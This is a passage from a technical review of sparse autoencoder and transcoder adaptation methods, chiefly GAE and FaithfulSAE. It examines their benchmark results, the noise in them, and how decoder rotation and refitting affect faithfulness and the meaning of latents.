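| SAE Boost | 0.0120 | 0.0098 | 0.0448 | 0.0211 | 0.0152 | 0.0166 |
| FaithfulSAE | 0.0262 | 0.0074 | 0.0278 | 0.0307 | 0.0205 | 0.0514 |
| GAE | 0.0011 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 | 0.0207 | 0.0098 | 0.0163 |

GAE changed the loss least in all six cases and had the best nComp in five. For transcoders, it had the best nComp in all six cases and changed the loss least in five. It also beat dictionaries trained with tilted risk in every case. These results are impressive for a method that takes seconds, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of its lead.

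The competing methods could probably have done better. For example, retraining on FineWeb produced an SAE that did worse on FineWeb than the old one. GAE, by contrast, was tuned separately for each network and kind of text, using nComp and the change in loss on held-out target data.

The loss figures also look noisy. Lim and colleagues scored only the last token of 1,000 prompts per case and gave no error bars for these comparisons. For the GPT-2 transcoder repair on HaluEval, the change in loss was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096, and 0.0018 with 8,192. Many of the differences between methods are smaller than this variation.

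Some of the improvement does not depend on the input being new. On held-out text from the networks' usual training collections, GAE raised nComp from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder and from 1.438 to 1.508 for the Pythia SAE. Lim and colleagues suggest that each small sample has its own geometry, which GAE captures. For these two dictionaries, the gains on the three shifted kinds of text were about two to seven times as large, so most of the benefit there seems to depend on the shift.

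On Llama 3.1 8B, with a public Llama Scope SAE and HaluEval prompts, the gains were small. nComp rose from 0.7892 to 0.7936, and the change in loss fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602. A related score, which averages the effect of removing between 1 and 128 latents, rose from 0.5719 to 0.5972. GAE still beat fine-tuning and SAE Boost on all three measures, and it took about 30 seconds, while fine-tuning took more than five hours. But without error bars, the 0.0044 gain in nComp is hard to distinguish from no gain.

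### Training on the network's own text

FaithfulSAE, one of the methods in the comparison, addresses a different mismatch. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) worry that an SAE's training text may contain material the network never learned to handle, which could produce latents that reflect the text more than the network. They therefore give the network only the start-of-text marker, have it generate text (usually about 100 million tokens), and train a TopK SAE on its activations on that text.

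To test stability, the FaithfulSAE paper trained each SAE from two random starting points and counted the latents that had a counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents had one when the SAE was trained on the network's own text, compared with 13–22% for three instruction datasets. Web text, however, usually did as well or better. For Llama 3.2 3B, the network's own text gave 18%, and two web datasets gave 22% each. The network's own text did better when classifiers were built on the SAEs, beating web text in 12 of 18 comparisons.

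The method is unlikely to fill gaps on a particular kind of text, because an unprompted network seldom generates text about rare subjects. Gemma 2B's texts began with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary, though they used 93% of them overall. In Lim and colleagues' tests, FaithfulSAE changed the loss less than the unadapted dictionary in only 6 of 12 cases, counting SAEs and transcoders together. Someone with very little target text could instead have the network continue short passages from it, which would at least produce text on the right subject.

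### Closing the gap can make the explanation worse

The most informative experiment separates the two steps of the repair. Lim and colleagues ran it on the GPT-2 transcoder with HaluEval prompts:

| Decoder | Faithfulness gap | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0.44 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The rotation closed the gap completely, but nComp fell by two-fifths. The refit then raised nComp to its highest value but reopened part of the gap. Lim and colleagues explain that the rotation disrupts the match between encoder and decoder. A latent still fires on the same inputs, but what it now adds to the reconstruction may not suit them.

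Methods that only match the geometry of old and new data also did badly elsewhere. Lim and colleagues applied two of them, subspace alignment and CORAL, to the decoder of the Pythia SAE on FineWeb. nComp fell from 1.54 to 1.09 with subspace alignment and to 1.25 with CORAL, while the change in loss rose from 0.02 to 0.13 and 0.17, respectively.

Rotation is not always harmful. All three GPT-2 SAE results for GAE in the tables above come from rotation alone, with $r = 512$. Two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 256 dimensions, so this rotation may disturb the dictionary less than one with $r = 32$, the value in the transcoder experiment. The exact benefit is uncertain, because the smallest change in loss in a separate test of different ranks on HaluEval was 0.0049, at $r = 640$, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.0017 in the table.

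A dictionary can also improve without closing its gap. Fine-tuning the GPT-2 transcoder left angles of 40 to 90 degrees between its main directions and the target's, but cut the change in loss on HaluEval from 0.0473 to 0.0105. Lim and colleagues describe closing the gap as necessary and sufficient for better faithfulness. Their proof supports this for the projection loss, but in their experiments the effect on the network improved while the gap remained.

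A high nComp also doesn't mean the explanation is good. nComp starts from the logit the network produces with the reconstruction, so it doesn't measure whether the network does the same thing with the original activation. The score can exceed 1 when the other latents lower the target token's logit. A score of 1.946 means that removing 32 latents lowers the logit almost twice as much as removing all of them.

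### SAEs are misaligned on their own training text

For the diagnosis to work, a dictionary should at least be aligned with the text it learned from. Lim and colleagues report gaps for $r = 64$, which convert into the share of the active subspace that the dictionary's main directions cover, $1 - D^2/2r$:

| Dictionary | Training text | FineWeb | Edgar | HaluEval | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
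| GPT-2 transcoder | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| Pythia transcoder | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-2 SAE | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Pythia SAE | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The transcoders roughly fit the theory, but the SAEs don't, because they cover only about a quarter of the active subspace even on their training text. On that text, the GPT-2 SAE's gap is 9.76, out of a possible 11.31.

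The likely reason is that a decoder's main directions depend on how many latents point in each direction, while the active subspace depends on how much energy the activations have in each direction. A very strong, common feature may need only one latent, which thousands of latents for rarer features can outweigh. An SAE can then reconstruct the strong feature perfectly even though the decoder's main directions miss it.

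The GPT-2 SAE's results on financial filings fit this explanation. Its main directions cover the active subspace no better than random directions would, but splicing in its reconstructions changes the loss by only 0.0089 nats. On FineWeb, where the coverage is four times as high, the change is 0.0185 nats. The two texts differ in other ways, but a measure of misalignment should at least flag the text where the dictionary does more damage.

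### What a frozen encoder can and cannot repair

GAE can't add a latent or change when one fires. In the earlier three-dimensional example, no latent fires on (0, 0, 2), so changing the decoder's directions wouldn't alter that activation's reconstruction, though changing its constant term could. The dictionaries trained without pictures of tench are a more realistic case. Their best score for identifying tench, 0.80, depends only on which latents fire, so no change to the decoder could raise it.

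If a latent does fire on a new feature, the refit can reconstruct that feature by giving the latent a new meaning. On (1.2, 0, 1.6), the first latent fires at 1.2 because the new feature overlaps with it. If the latent's old feature never occurs in the target text, a refit without penalties would turn the latent to (1, 0, 1.33), which is the new feature's direction. The reconstruction then becomes perfect and the coverage gap closes, but anyone who still uses the label from the training text will think the old feature is present.

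Dorrell's latent for islands and beaches fired inside nested indentation in code. A refit on code could give it a direction that suits indentation, which would make its old label wrong. Researchers therefore need to relabel the latents after a refit, using passages from the target text.

Lim and colleagues checked whether latents keep their effect on the network's output. They estimated how much each latent directly promotes a word by multiplying the latent's strength by the match between its decoder direction and the word's output vector. In one example, where GPT-2 predicts "American", the three most important latents originally promoted unrelated words 0.55 more than nationalities. After the repair, they promoted nationalities 1.39 more than unrelated words.

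A broader test gave much smaller changes. Lim and colleagues chose three latents each for nationalities, first names and professions, using the original dictionary and ordinary text, then tested them on new HaluEval prompts:

| Concept | Original | Rotated | Rotated and refitted | Kept the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 94.4% |
| First name | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.72 | 96.1% |
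| Profession | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 92.8% |

The first three numeric columns show how much more the latents promoted words for their own concept than unrelated words. The latents evidently kept most of their effect, and their effects before and after correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. This is good evidence for those nine latents, all of which concern common concepts.

Latents for rare concepts are at greater risk because if a latent never fires in the sample, the data don't constrain its direction, and the penalties leave it exactly where the rotation put it. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has about a 2% chance of appearing among 2,048 activations. In two of the Pythia SAE results, $r$ was 4, so the rotation moved all 65,536 directions into 4 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the latents that never fired stayed there. A rare feature unrelated to those four dimensions would have a cosine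 of about 0.04 with the nearest direction inside them. The repair could therefore create a coverage gap for a drug that the original dictionary had covered.

A refit without the rotation can still help separate misalignment from incompleteness if one compares the result with a reference dictionary. The Qwen SAE had an FVU of 0.545 on Russian and the fully fine-tuned version had 0.171, so the excess error was 0.374. Suppose refitting only the decoder lowered the FVU to 0.45. Better directions for the existing latents would then account for about a quarter of the excess error, and the rest would require new latents or a different encoder. That quarter is an upper estimate of misalignment, because some of the existing latents may have taken on new meanings.
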